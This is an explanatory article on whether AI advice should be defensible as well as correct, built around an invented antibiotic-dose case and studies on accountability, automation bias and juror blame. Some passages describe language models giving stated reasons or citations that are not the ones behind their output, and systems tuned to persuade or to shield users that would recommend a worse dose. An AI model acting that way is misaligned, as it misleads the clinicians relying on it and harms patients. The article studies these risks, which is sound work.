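# Should AI advice be defensible as well as correct?

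## How does defensible advice differ from correct advice?

Advice is correct if it picks the right option, and defensible if it equips its user to justify the resulting decision to a third party who may ask for reasons, such as an employer, a court, a patient or a child. Advice is often both, because good reasons tend to lead to good decisions, but it can be one without the other. AI advice is a recommendation that a computer system makes to a person, who then decides what to do. Physicians get it about drugs, loan officers about borrowers, lawyers about precedents, and social workers about families. In most of these jobs, the person has to answer to someone else for the decision. Work on the subject comes from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, and has no single founding text.

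### One dose, four boxes

Take an invented case. A man of thirty is in intensive care with a serious infection after a road accident. The hospital's guideline dose for the antibiotic he needs is 1 gram every eight hours. The hospital's AI system recommends 2 grams. In some young accident victims the kidneys flush the drug out so fast that the usual dose never reaches a useful level, and for them 2 grams is right. In a patient with failing kidneys, 2 grams could build up and cause seizures. The physician has to choose and sign, and if things go badly she will have to account for herself to the family, the hospital's review panel and possibly a court. (Experimenters have put cases of roughly this shape to mock jurors.)

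In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 physicians in the United States about a mock AI tool for choosing drugs and doses. The title quotes one of the physicians about the liability that stays with the prescriber.

Changing a few facts puts the case in each of four boxes:

| | Defensible | Not defensible |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The system recommends 2 grams, shows this morning's test of how fast the patient's kidneys clear the drug, and links the page of hospital policy that allows a higher dose when clearance is fast. He needed 2 grams. | The system recommends 2 grams and displays "confidence 94%". He needed 2 grams, but the physician cannot tell anyone why. |
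| **Wrong** | The system recommends 1 gram and links the guideline, which does give 1 gram. Nothing in the chart suggests unusual kidneys. He needed 2 grams, and the infection spreads. | The system recommends 2 grams without reasons, having read a test result that belongs to another patient. His own kidneys are failing, and he has a seizure. |

Correct advice that comes without reasons is hard for a physician to defend. If she follows it and the patient recovers, probably nobody asks why. But if he has a seizure from some unrelated cause, her notes contain only a number and a percentage to support her choice. So even if she believes the system, she might prescribe 1 gram instead of the dose it recommends. This would be a defensive decision, meaning that she chooses an option she thinks is second best because it is safer for her if she is blamed. The patient then doesn't benefit from the correct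 advice. If she instead follows advice that is wrong but defensible, she is well protected from blame and the patient is worse off, even though nobody has behaved badly.

Defensibility also depends on who receives the advice. A kidney specialist given only "2 grams" could read the chart and work out the missing reasons herself, but a first-year resident probably could not.

### Correct once, accurate over many

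A recommendation is correct if it picks the option that is actually best for this patient, by the standard that applies to the decision (here, his recovery weighed against side effects). A system's accuracy is the share of its recommendations that are correct over many cases.

Suppose 100 patients look alike on everything the hospital can measure, but 90 of them would do best on 2 grams and 10 on 1 gram. A system that recommends 2 grams to all of them is 90% accurate, and no system using the same measurements could do better. The other ten patients still get the wrong dose, even though a physician who followed the advice for one of them made a reasonable choice given the evidence.

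Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, but a physician should give more weight to those that do more harm. Suppose the extra gram improves health by 1 unit for each of the 90 patients it helps, and causes a seizure in each of the other 10, a loss of 20 units each. Compared with giving everyone 1 gram, following the accurate system changes total health by 90 × 1 − 10 × 20 = −110 units. The guideline dose is therefore the better policy, even though it is right for only one patient in ten. So it can be reasonable to refuse advice that is probably correct.

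Police officers can also make a good decision that ends in a death, or a poor one that does no harm. The College of Policing's *Risk* (2013), the official guidance for policing in England and Wales, says reviewers should judge a decision by how the officer made it and carried it out, and by the standards of the time. They should apply the standard of care from negligence law, which is what a reasonably careful professional would have done in the same circumstances.

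### Three meanings of "defensible"

According to the same guidance, a decision tends to be defensible when officers have collected and evaluated the available information, followed policy, used reliable assessment methods where these exist, taken all reasonable steps, communicated with managers and other agencies, and recorded what they decided. Most of these criteria concern process, so an officer could meet nearly all of them and still choose badly. This is presumably one reason the College of Policing separately requires officers to weigh likely benefits against likely harms.

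"Defensible" can mean that sound reasons support the decision, even if nobody accepts them. It can also mean that the third party finds the reasons satisfactory, even if they are unsound. Or it can mean that a record shows the person reached the decision in the expected way. In the antibiotic case, each of these can be true without the other two.

*Sound reasons alone.* On a busy night the system shows the physician a genuine test result with fast clearance. She follows the reasoning, agrees, prescribes 2 grams and writes down only the dose. Months later the review panel compares the dose with the guideline. Her account of the test now looks like something she put together afterwards, and the panel does not believe it. (The police guidance warns that people may read a record completed after the harm as an attempt to slant or falsify it.)

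*Accepted reasons alone.* A patient's family asks why he is getting double the normal dose. The physician has not checked his kidney function and has recorded nothing, but satisfies the family by replying that the country's best specialists helped build the AI system. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explainable AI, gives a nearly identical reply as its example of a justification that may persuade people without being genuine.

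A documented process alone does not make advice defensible. Suppose the physician checks the guideline, calls the pharmacist and records both steps, but neither of them notices that the test result on her screen belongs to another patient. Her file is complete, but the reasons for the 2-gram dose are bad, and the file will not satisfy the family or the panel once they learn of the mix-up.

Whether a reason is accepted also depends on who is asking for it. One physician in the interviews by Mansi and colleagues would have kept the AI tool's role from patients, for fear of looking no better than a computer. Several wanted hospital policy displayed beside the recommendation, because a hospital will back physicians who follow its policy. One of these added that hospital practice sometimes differs slightly from the wider profession's standards, so a reason that satisfies an employer may not satisfy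 an outside expert. Another had testified in a malpractice case in which a physician consulted a colleague and then departed from professional guidelines, and the patient was harmed. The physician was held liable despite the consultation.

Domakin (2022), in *Defensible decision-making in children's social care*, asks social workers to explain in a child's file how and why they made decisions, in clear and respectful language, because the file belongs to the child. A log of completed steps might satisfy an auditor, but the child would learn very little from it.

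### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

An explanation describes how a system arrived at its output, while a justification gives reasons why the output is right or acceptable. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) cites researchers who treat the two words as synonyms, but the distinction is established. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a justification gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made.

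According to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), an explanation should answer at least one of these questions: what were the main factors, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar cases get different decisions? Suppose that in the antibiotic case the main factor was the ward. The system has learned from old records that patients on the accident ward tend to need more of the drug, and if someone changes the ward on the chart, the recommendation drops to 1 gram. This is a good explanation, but it would not justify the dose to a review panel, because the ward is only a stand-in for fast clearance, which would justify it. The physician could also justify 2 grams with a kidney test that the system never used.

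In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant. A technical method might show that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. This explains how the model works, but not whether the lender was entitled to refuse. Górski uses two terms from the philosophy of science, the "context of discovery" (how someone reached a result) and the "context of justification" (what supports it), and argues that consumers need the second.

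Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, draw the line between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Their example is a man who gives blood because he wants a free test for a disease he may be carrying. His motive explains the donation and does not justify it, since he could have seen his doctor without putting anyone at risk. They also point to appeal judges, who examine the reasons a trial judge gave and do not ordinarily investigate what really moved her. From this they conclude that people can trust a reliable AI system whose decisions are justifiable even if nobody can explain them. (Whether people deserve reasons at all when the advice is accurate is a further dispute.)

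Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that the analogy has a limit, since evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter. Similarly, if the physician learned that the system had read another patient's test, she might still find grounds for 2 grams of the antibiotic, but she would want to start again. How a system reached its output can be evidence that something is wrong with its stated reasons, so explanations are still useful even to someone who only wants a justification.

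That use depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the reasons. They suggest that plausible but unfaithful reasons may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they test faithfulness indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring it as an open problem.

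### How a language model produces reasons and citations

Much current AI advice comes from language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. It produces a recommended dose, the reason given for it and the reference at the end by this same process, and nothing in the process forces the stated reason to match how the model settled on the dose. Many models write out some working before they answer, but they generate that working in the same way.

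A model that writes from memory can cite a guideline that does not exist, so developers often add retrieval. A search program finds the most relevant passages in a collection of documents, such as a hospital's policies, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes an answer and marks which passage goes with which sentence. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The order of steps varies. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods for tying generated text to evidence, 58% of the approaches that draw on outside evidence retrieve documents before writing, 18% write first and look for support afterwards, 4% search while writing, and 20% use documents already supplied by the user or the task.

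Citation support means that a cited source backs the statement attached to it. A citation can have support and still be unfaithful. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that agrees. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and found a document to match. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes the second case as writing the answer first and then attaching whatever passage looks close enough.

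Support matters more for the physician tonight. If the linked page does allow 2 grams when clearance is fast, she can show it to the panel even if the model didn't base its advice on it. Faithfulness matters when she judges whether the link is evidence that the dose is right, because a model that settles on a dose and then looks for a source that agrees may well find a respectable-looking page for a wrong dose too.

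### What should the system aim for?

Developers tune a model by rewarding the outputs they prefer, so somebody has to decide what earns the reward.

If the reward is for accuracy, the system might pick up the pattern in the ward records and recommend 2 grams to the right patients, but offer no reasons anyone could use. If the reward is for persuading third parties, the system would probably come to recommend 1 gram, because the guideline dose is the easiest to defend, or learn to argue well for whichever dose it had picked. If the reward is for reasons that a reader can check, where each step points to something in the chart or in a document, the system might hold back a correct recommendation of 2 grams when its only evidence is a statistical pattern. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating justifications at all, because they think people should weigh competing values. On that view,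 the system could supply facts and sources, but the physician would have to build the case herself.

The three designs would recommend the same dose for most patients on the ward. Their recommendations would differ for the man whose kidneys clear the drug too fast, a problem the guideline does not mention. Which design should the hospital want?

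## Does having to justify a decision make it better or worse?

A physician who knows she will have to explain a dose may check the chart again before she signs. She may also prescribe whichever dose is easiest to explain, even if she thinks another would be better. Researchers have found evidence of both effects, and in some experiments having to give reasons changed almost nothing.

### Choosing second best

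Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration for their paper *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"). They explained what a defensive decision is, then asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past 12 months "had a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. About 80% of the managers reported at least one, and 17% said at least half of their ten were defensive.

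Some managers also gave examples. One kept a senior colleague in the team to avoid a confrontation, despite being fairly sure it would do damage. Sixteen months later, some services had stalled and staff were looking for other jobs. Another hired an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, although an outsider was better qualified. Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% of the examples and giving in to superiors for 19%. Managers rarely mentioned fear of legal consequences, which matters a great deal to physicians.

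The one-in-four figure is rough. It depends on what managers remembered and were willing to admit, and nobody checked whether the options they rejected would have turned out better. A "defensive component" is also a looser category than a defensive decision. Of the 386 managers who offered an example, 88 described something that the researchers did not count as defensive decision making, so a fair number of people may have misunderstood the question. Even some of the examples that did count, such as staying with a bad IT supplier because finding another would take effort, look more like inertia than self-protection. But people tend to under-report behaviour that makes them look bad. The survey invitation also went down through six levels of management, and a boss who feared the answers could choose not to forward it. For these reasons, Artinger and colleagues think their estimate is conservative.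 The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the survey, *Play it safe!* (2019), mentions preliminary findings that defensive decisions are even more common in private companies.

Defensive decisions seem to be nearly universal in medicine. *Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 93% of 824 American physicians said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. The cost is much less clear. Marx-Fleck and colleagues give an estimate of 2–3% of American health spending, while Artinger and colleagues cite one of 30%.

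The option that protects the decision maker is sometimes the riskier one. Marx-Fleck and colleagues mention financial analysts who knew before the 2008 crash that their firms held toxic assets. They kept quiet and went along with everyone else, because they would have taken the blame if they had sold and the bubble had not burst.

### The arithmetic of blame

Suppose that 2 grams of the antibiotic fails in 10% of patients like the man in intensive care, and the guideline dose of 1 gram fails in 15%. When 2 grams fails, somebody blames the physician 60% of the time, because she departed from the guideline. When 1 gram fails, somebody blames her only 10% of the time. (These rates are invented.)

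| Per 1,000 patients | 2 grams | 1 gram (guideline) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments that fail | 100 | 150 |
| Failures for which somebody blames the physician | 60 | 15 |

The better dose fails in 10% of patients, and the doctor is blamed for 60% of those failures, so her chance of blame is 6%. The guideline dose of 1 gram fails in 15% of patients, but she is blamed for only 10% of those failures, so her chance of blame is 1.5%. If she always prescribes the guideline dose, she avoids 45 accusations per 1,000 patients, but 50 more treatments fail. An AI system designed to keep its users out of trouble would recommend 1 gram.

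She doesn't have to be especially selfish to agree with it. Let H be how much she minds a failed treatment, and K how much she minds blame on top of that. She will prefer 1 gram if

0.15H + 0.015K < 0.10H + 0.06K,

which simplifies to K > 1.11H. So a physician who minds blame only slightly more than she minds the failure itself will choose the worse dose.

The same calculation shows how defensible advice could change a physician's decision. Suppose she minds blame twice as much as failure (K = 2H). Her expected loss is 0.15H + 0.03H = 0.18H with the guideline dose and 0.10H + 0.12H = 0.22H with 2 grams, so she avoids 2 grams. Now suppose the system shows her the kidney test and the hospital's policy on higher doses, and with these in her notes people blame her for only 30% of failures at 2 grams instead of 60%. Her expected loss with 2 grams falls to 0.10H + 0.06H = 0.16H, so she prescribes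 it. She is still more likely to be blamed with 2 grams than with the guideline dose (3% against 1.5%). The advice changes her decision as long as it brings the share of failures she is blamed for at 2 grams below 40%.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others. The definition comes from *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the experiments up to that time. Under outcome accountability, the physician has to answer for whether the patient recovered. Under process accountability, she has to answer for how she decided, for instance whether she looked at the kidney test and read the policy. Most workplaces mix the two.

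Patil, Vieider and Tetlock set out the usual arguments in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014). People who favour process accountability say it is unfair to hold staff responsible for things they cannot control, because that rewards or punishes them for luck. They also say that process accountability gives staff something to act on. By contrast, two psychologists say that telling someone only to get good results is a bit like shouting "get a hit" at a batter. People who favour outcome accountability reply that process accountability turns into ritual, in which employees follow the approved steps and, when the result is bad, say they did everything they could.

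Process accountability has mostly done well in laboratory experiments. According to Patil and colleagues, it has made people less likely to keep putting money into failing projects, and has brought their probability estimates closer to how often events occur. But Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what the evaluator regarded as a good procedure, so their safest course was to think the problem through from several sides. An employee usually knows exactly what the approved procedure is and can follow it without much thought. Participants who had to explain their method also often expected an interview, which might have made them feel respected, while those who had to answer for results were sometimes offered only a bonus for doing well.

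### A ten-month forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested both kinds of accountability in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The test ran from August 2014 to June 2015, much longer than a laboratory session. Participants gave probabilities for up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They could write down their reasons, and could change their forecasts until a question closed.

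The researchers gave 1,850 volunteers the same 90-minute course in forecasting and then divided them at random. They told one group that only accuracy counted, however its members arrived at their forecasts. They told another that only the quality of its reasoning counted, and that bad luck on a question would not hurt anyone's score. A hybrid group had to answer for both, with equal weight, and a comparison group had no accountability.

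Half of each person's process score, which graded their reasoning, came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful they found the person's written explanations.

The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores. A Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible answer and the truth (1 for what happened, 0 for what didn't). On a question with two possible answers, someone who gives 75% to the right one scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

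| Group had to answer for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | How often its written reasons led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

On yes-or-no questions, 0.277 is roughly equivalent to always giving the right answer a 63% probability, and 0.330 to always giving it 59%. The gap between the outcome and process groups grew as the season went on. It was smaller when Chang and colleagues compared individual forecasters instead of group averages, and one of their two measures of individual accuracy showed no significant overall difference.

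The group with no accountability did much worse than a matching outcome group, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 (lower is better). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers recruited the unaccountable forecasters separately and gave them no training or feedback. They acknowledge that the comparison was not properly random.

The last column of the table is perhaps more important for AI advice. Forecasters who had to answer for their reasoning wrote more convincing reasons. When readers changed their forecasts in response, they became more accurate 85% of the time, so the process group passed on more useful knowledge overall. But the average improvement per change was about the same whichever group had written the reasons. The extra persuasiveness did no harm in the tournament, where most of the advice was good and the readers were trained forecasters. It could do damage if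 the advice were worse and the reader less expert.

In every group, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate, yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, came last. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who concentrate on following good practice experiment less, and so miss lessons from events that the guidelines don't cover. Differences in feedback could also be part of the explanation. The outcome and hybrid groups received an accuracy score every time a question closed, while the process group learned how events turned out but got its accuracy scores only after the season ended. So the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of having to answer for results from the effect of receiving accuracy scores more often.

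Artinger and colleagues advise organisations to do the opposite and reward a good process, because nobody can control outcomes. Their survey didn't compare rewarding process with rewarding outcomes, so this is an argument rather than a finding. But the forecasting result doesn't refute it, because the forecasters had no safe second-best option to choose. A Brier score gives people the best expected result when they state the probability they really believe. Families and review panels don't judge physicians this way. In the antibiotic example, they blame the physician for 60% of failures with 2 grams but only 10% with 1 gram. If they blamed her for 60% of failures with either dose, her chance of blame would be 6% with 2 grams and 9% with 1 gram, and outcome accountability would push her towards the better dose.

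The tournament was also unusually good for learning from results, because it had more than a hundred questions with definite answers. The physician, by contrast, treats one patient at a time and rarely finds out what the other dose would have done.

### Reasons that are easy to give

Having to justify a choice can draw people towards options that are easy to defend. Suppose a clinic is choosing between a cheap scanner and a sharp one, and the salesman offers a third that costs as much as the sharp one but takes blurrier pictures. The third makes the sharp one easier to defend, because the buyers can point to something it clearly beats. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, and Patil and colleagues cite evidence that pressure to justify one's procedure makes people more prone to it. Itamar Simonson had reported in 1989 that people who expected to justify their choices of consumer products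 tended to be swayed more by decoys, and by the appeal of a middle option. An AI system that lists alternatives for a physician could influence her in the same way just by including an obviously poor one, even if nobody intended it.

The effect of having to justify a decision also depends on the audience. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to. Reasons that an audience accepts may or may not be sound.

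In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) found no evidence that people think harder when they have to explain themselves. They showed 144 people pictures of bugs and asked them to learn how poisonous each one was from its legs, antennae, wings and spots. In each of 250 practice rounds, participants guessed and then saw the right answer. In 20 of those rounds, chosen at random, people in one group also had to explain their judgment well enough for someone else to reproduce it.

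In the first experiment, toxicity depended on combinations of features. People usually do better on such tasks by remembering similar bugs than by working out a rule, so the researchers expected that having to explain would make them less accurate by pushing them towards rules. In a second experiment with 110 people, toxicity was a simple weighted sum of the features, so rules worked well and the researchers expected explaining to help. But in both experiments, the people who gave reasons were about as accurate as those who did not, and used the same mix of strategies. They were slightly less confident immediately after explaining themselves.

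Hoffmann and colleagues also graded the explanations, and people who gave better ones were not noticeably better at judging bugs. If that holds for professionals, a review panel cannot learn much about whether a dose was right from how well the physician explains it. It may not hold, because judging the bugs was an unfamiliar task that people could learn without being able to say how they did it, whereas a physician is supposed to know why kidney clearance matters. The demand for reasons was also mild, and everyone earned money for accuracy, so even the comparison group was somewhat accountable for outcomes.

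Many of the older experiments compared process accountability with outcome accountability and had no group with neither. Hoffmann and colleagues think that answering for outcomes may have made people's decisions worse, which would make process accountability look helpful even if it had no effect.

### Checking the machine or hiding behind it

Automated aids create new ways to make mistakes. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, from commission errors, where they follow the aid although other information contradicts it. Both belong to automation bias. (How often they happen depends a lot on the task.)

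Accountability seems to reduce students' errors with automated aids. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias in people who felt accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported that the effect depended on what people were accountable for. Automation bias fell when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates tried to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat, using an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not when they were held accountable.

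Professional pilots were harder to influence than students. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots in simulated flights in modern computerised cockpits and found that the experimenters' accountability instructions had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to report feeling accountable. Either way, people who are already responsible for passengers' lives at work may gain little from an experimenter's reminder. Physicians who use AI tools are probably more like the pilots than like the students.

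Accountability also can't help people who have nothing to check the advice against. In a flight task that Skitka gave to students, the automated aid sometimes made mistakes but the other instruments were always right. The students knew this and could catch the aid's mistakes by checking the instruments. A physician who sees only "2 grams, confidence 94%" may feel just as responsible but has no such way to check the recommendation.

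Pressure to justify can also make people rely more on an algorithm. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 people online to imagine that they owned a certain house and to estimate its value. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, and others had to state it on a loan application, where a lender might question it. Each person made an estimate, received advice 6% below it from either a human estate agent or an algorithm, and then gave a final figure. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

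weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

Someone who starts at $300,000, hears $282,000 and settles on $291,000 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5.

When people knew nothing about the adviser's track record, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.53 if they were thinking of selling and 0.72 if they were filling in the loan form. On the loan form, they gave the human agent's advice a weight of only 0.58. The researchers think people like having an algorithm's support because it looks objective to others. In a follow-up experiment, people whose goal was to be objective favoured the algorithm more than people whose goal was to be accurate. This is some evidence that people use an algorithm's advice as a reason others will accept, somewhat independently of whether they think it is right.

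When people filling in the loan form were also told that 90% of the adviser's past estimates had been accurate, they trusted the human agent more (0.79) but gave the algorithm about the same weight (0.70). So showing a system's accuracy may do little to increase trust among users who have to justify their decisions.

People relied more on the algorithm for the loan form, but the researchers hadn't set out to test this, and the loan group felt only slightly more pressure to justify themselves, at 3.82 on a seven-point scale against 3.44. The house was imaginary and had no true value, so nobody can say whether the extra reliance was appropriate. According to Aghazadeh and colleagues, other studies of financial reporting have generally found that people give less weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human's, especially when they expect an inspection. Both results make sense if people are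 guessing what the third party will accept. A lender may be impressed by a property website's algorithm, while an inspector may want to hear that an expert looked at the accounts.

### When the demand for reasons helps

Lerner and Tetlock concluded from experiments up to 1999 that people examine their own thinking most critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how the decision was made.

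The antibiotic case meets only some of these demanding conditions. The review panel is well informed and entitled to ask for a justification. But the physician knows in advance what the panel is likely to approve, because the hospital publishes its guideline. Aghazadeh and colleagues mention an experiment in which junior auditors who knew their supervisor's view tended to supply evidence that agreed with it. Similarly, a physician might ask the AI system for a good reason to give 1 gram, and the system would probably provide one.

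Whether this does any harm depends on the guideline. Chang and colleagues expect process accountability to work best where standard practice is closely tied to good results. Holding the physician to the guideline protects patients with ordinary kidneys from her lapses and hunches, but the same pressure works against the young accident victim.

How people ask for a justification can matter too. Patil and colleagues point out that "justify your views" and "help us to understand" put the listener in quite different positions, though they say the effects of such wording need more study. In the German survey, managers whose teams looked for the causes of a failure instead of a culprit reported fewer defensive decisions (correlation −0.31). Since the same people described both their teams and their decisions, this doesn't show that making a team less focused on blame would change anyone's decisions.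 Marx-Fleck and colleagues surveyed 153 people twice and also found that those who felt safe to take risks in their teams decided less defensively. People worried about losing their jobs decided more defensively.

An organisation can ask about both reasons and results. The hybrid forecasters, who answered for both, were almost as accurate as the group that answered only for outcomes and almost as persuasive as the group that answered only for its reasoning. A hospital could similarly review a random sample of doses each month, looking at both the physician's reasons and the patient's recovery. The sample should include patients who did well, because otherwise a physician who gives 2 grams for good reasons will have to explain the failures but get no credit for the recoveries.

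## Whom do jurors and the public blame when AI advice is followed or refused?

People mostly blame whoever made the decision. In *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), 66.0% of the American public and 57.3% of physicians thought the physician should be responsible for an error in care delivered with AI. Fewer thought the vendor should be (32.9% of the public and 43.8% of physicians).

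A question that general doesn't show whether a physician is more likely to be blamed for following the advice or for refusing it. To find out, researchers write short accounts of a case that ended badly, change one fact between versions, and ask people to judge the physician's decision.

### Two doses of a cancer drug

The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen imagined a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. Negligence law tends to favour standard care, and in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) they warn that physicians who face liability for any departure from it are likely to reject counterintuitive advice even when it is correct.

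*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment conducted in March 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a scenario in which an AI system advised a physician on a patient's dose. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the physician either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in all four versions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability.

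Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They published in September 2026 but collected the answers in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether the care was good enough. In the United States, a jury usually decides this.

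| Dose the patient received | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The "about 6.1" comes from the paper's confidence intervals, because the printed average contains a misprint.)

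The table shows how much the AI's agreement adds when the treatment is the same. Among Americans in 2020, a physician who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was also 1.22 for the nonstandard dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one added only 0.68 points, so agreement with the AI raised the score more than agreement with ordinary medical practice did.

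By 2023 the American figures had shrunk to 0.42 for agreement with the AI and 0.29 for standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues call this a replication, and the four ratings come in the same order, but the effect of the AI's agreement is about a third of what it was. People may have become less impressed by AI over those three years, or the drop may be due to differences in method, since the two teams recruited through different companies and worded the question slightly differently.

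German adults cared more about standard care. The AI's agreement added 0.30 points when the physician gave the standard dose and a negligible 0.07 when she gave the nonstandard one. German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and among them the AI's agreement added about 0.75 points for the nonstandard dose and 0.24 for the standard one. They seem to treat an AI recommendation as permission to depart from usual practice, but with only about 60 physicians per version, the gap between 0.75 and 0.24 could easily be chance.

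A physician who has already seen the AI's advice can change the dose but not the recommendation, so she can only choose between accepting and refusing it. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants in every sample rated her higher for accepting. When it recommended the nonstandard dose, refusing brought her no clear benefit. Americans in 2023 rated her 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for refusing, and in 2020 they somewhat preferred that she accept (5.09 against 4.55). The invented blame rates in the antibiotic example, 60% for failures at 2 grams and 10% for failures at the guideline dose, therefore seem too far apart for a case in which an AI system had recommended 2 grams.

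Tobia and colleagues point out that because the treatment always caused harm, the AI's advice was wrong whenever the physician accepted it and right whenever she rejected it. The 1.22 points could therefore reflect either credit for following the AI or blame for ignoring a warning that proved correct. The experiment can't separate the two because it has no version in which the physician decides without AI.

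Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 people who failed comprehension questions. This left between 284 and 401 people in each of the four groups, so they probably excluded more people from some groups than from others. The results held up when the researchers included everyone.

### A missed brain bleed

Bernstein and colleagues included the missing comparison in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Jurors sided with the patient if they answered no to the question "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?", which Xi and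 Shroff (2025) give in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

| What participants read about the brain bleed case | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and only 1% of the scans it passes as normal are abnormal | 34.0% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

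When the AI had made the same mistake, it helped the radiologist little, if at all: 50.0% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI, and that difference could be chance. Radiologists who had overruled a correct AI did much worse than those with no AI. The chest case followed the same pattern. When the AI had found the abnormality, 78.7% sided with the patient, compared with about 64–65% when the AI had missed it or there was no AI. If the same holds for chemotherapy, most of the effect there comes from penalizing doctors who reject good advice, rather than rewarding those who follow bad advice.

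Learning the AI's error rates changed people's minds in a way that isn't obviously justified. Bernstein thinks people tend to see AI as magic, and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. That could explain the leniency of another group, who read that the AI had found the bleed but that half of its alarms are false. It doesn't explain the drop from 50.0% to 34.0%, because those participants learned that the AI is almost always right when it labels a scan normal. Presumably they concluded that a bleed missed by both the radiologist and such a good system must have been very hard to see.

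But a 1% error rate of this kind may mean very little. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 scans show bleeding. A program that calls every scan normal would be wrong about those 10, which is also a 1% error rate. Its agreement with the radiologist would have no value as evidence, yet a lawyer could quote the same figure to a jury.

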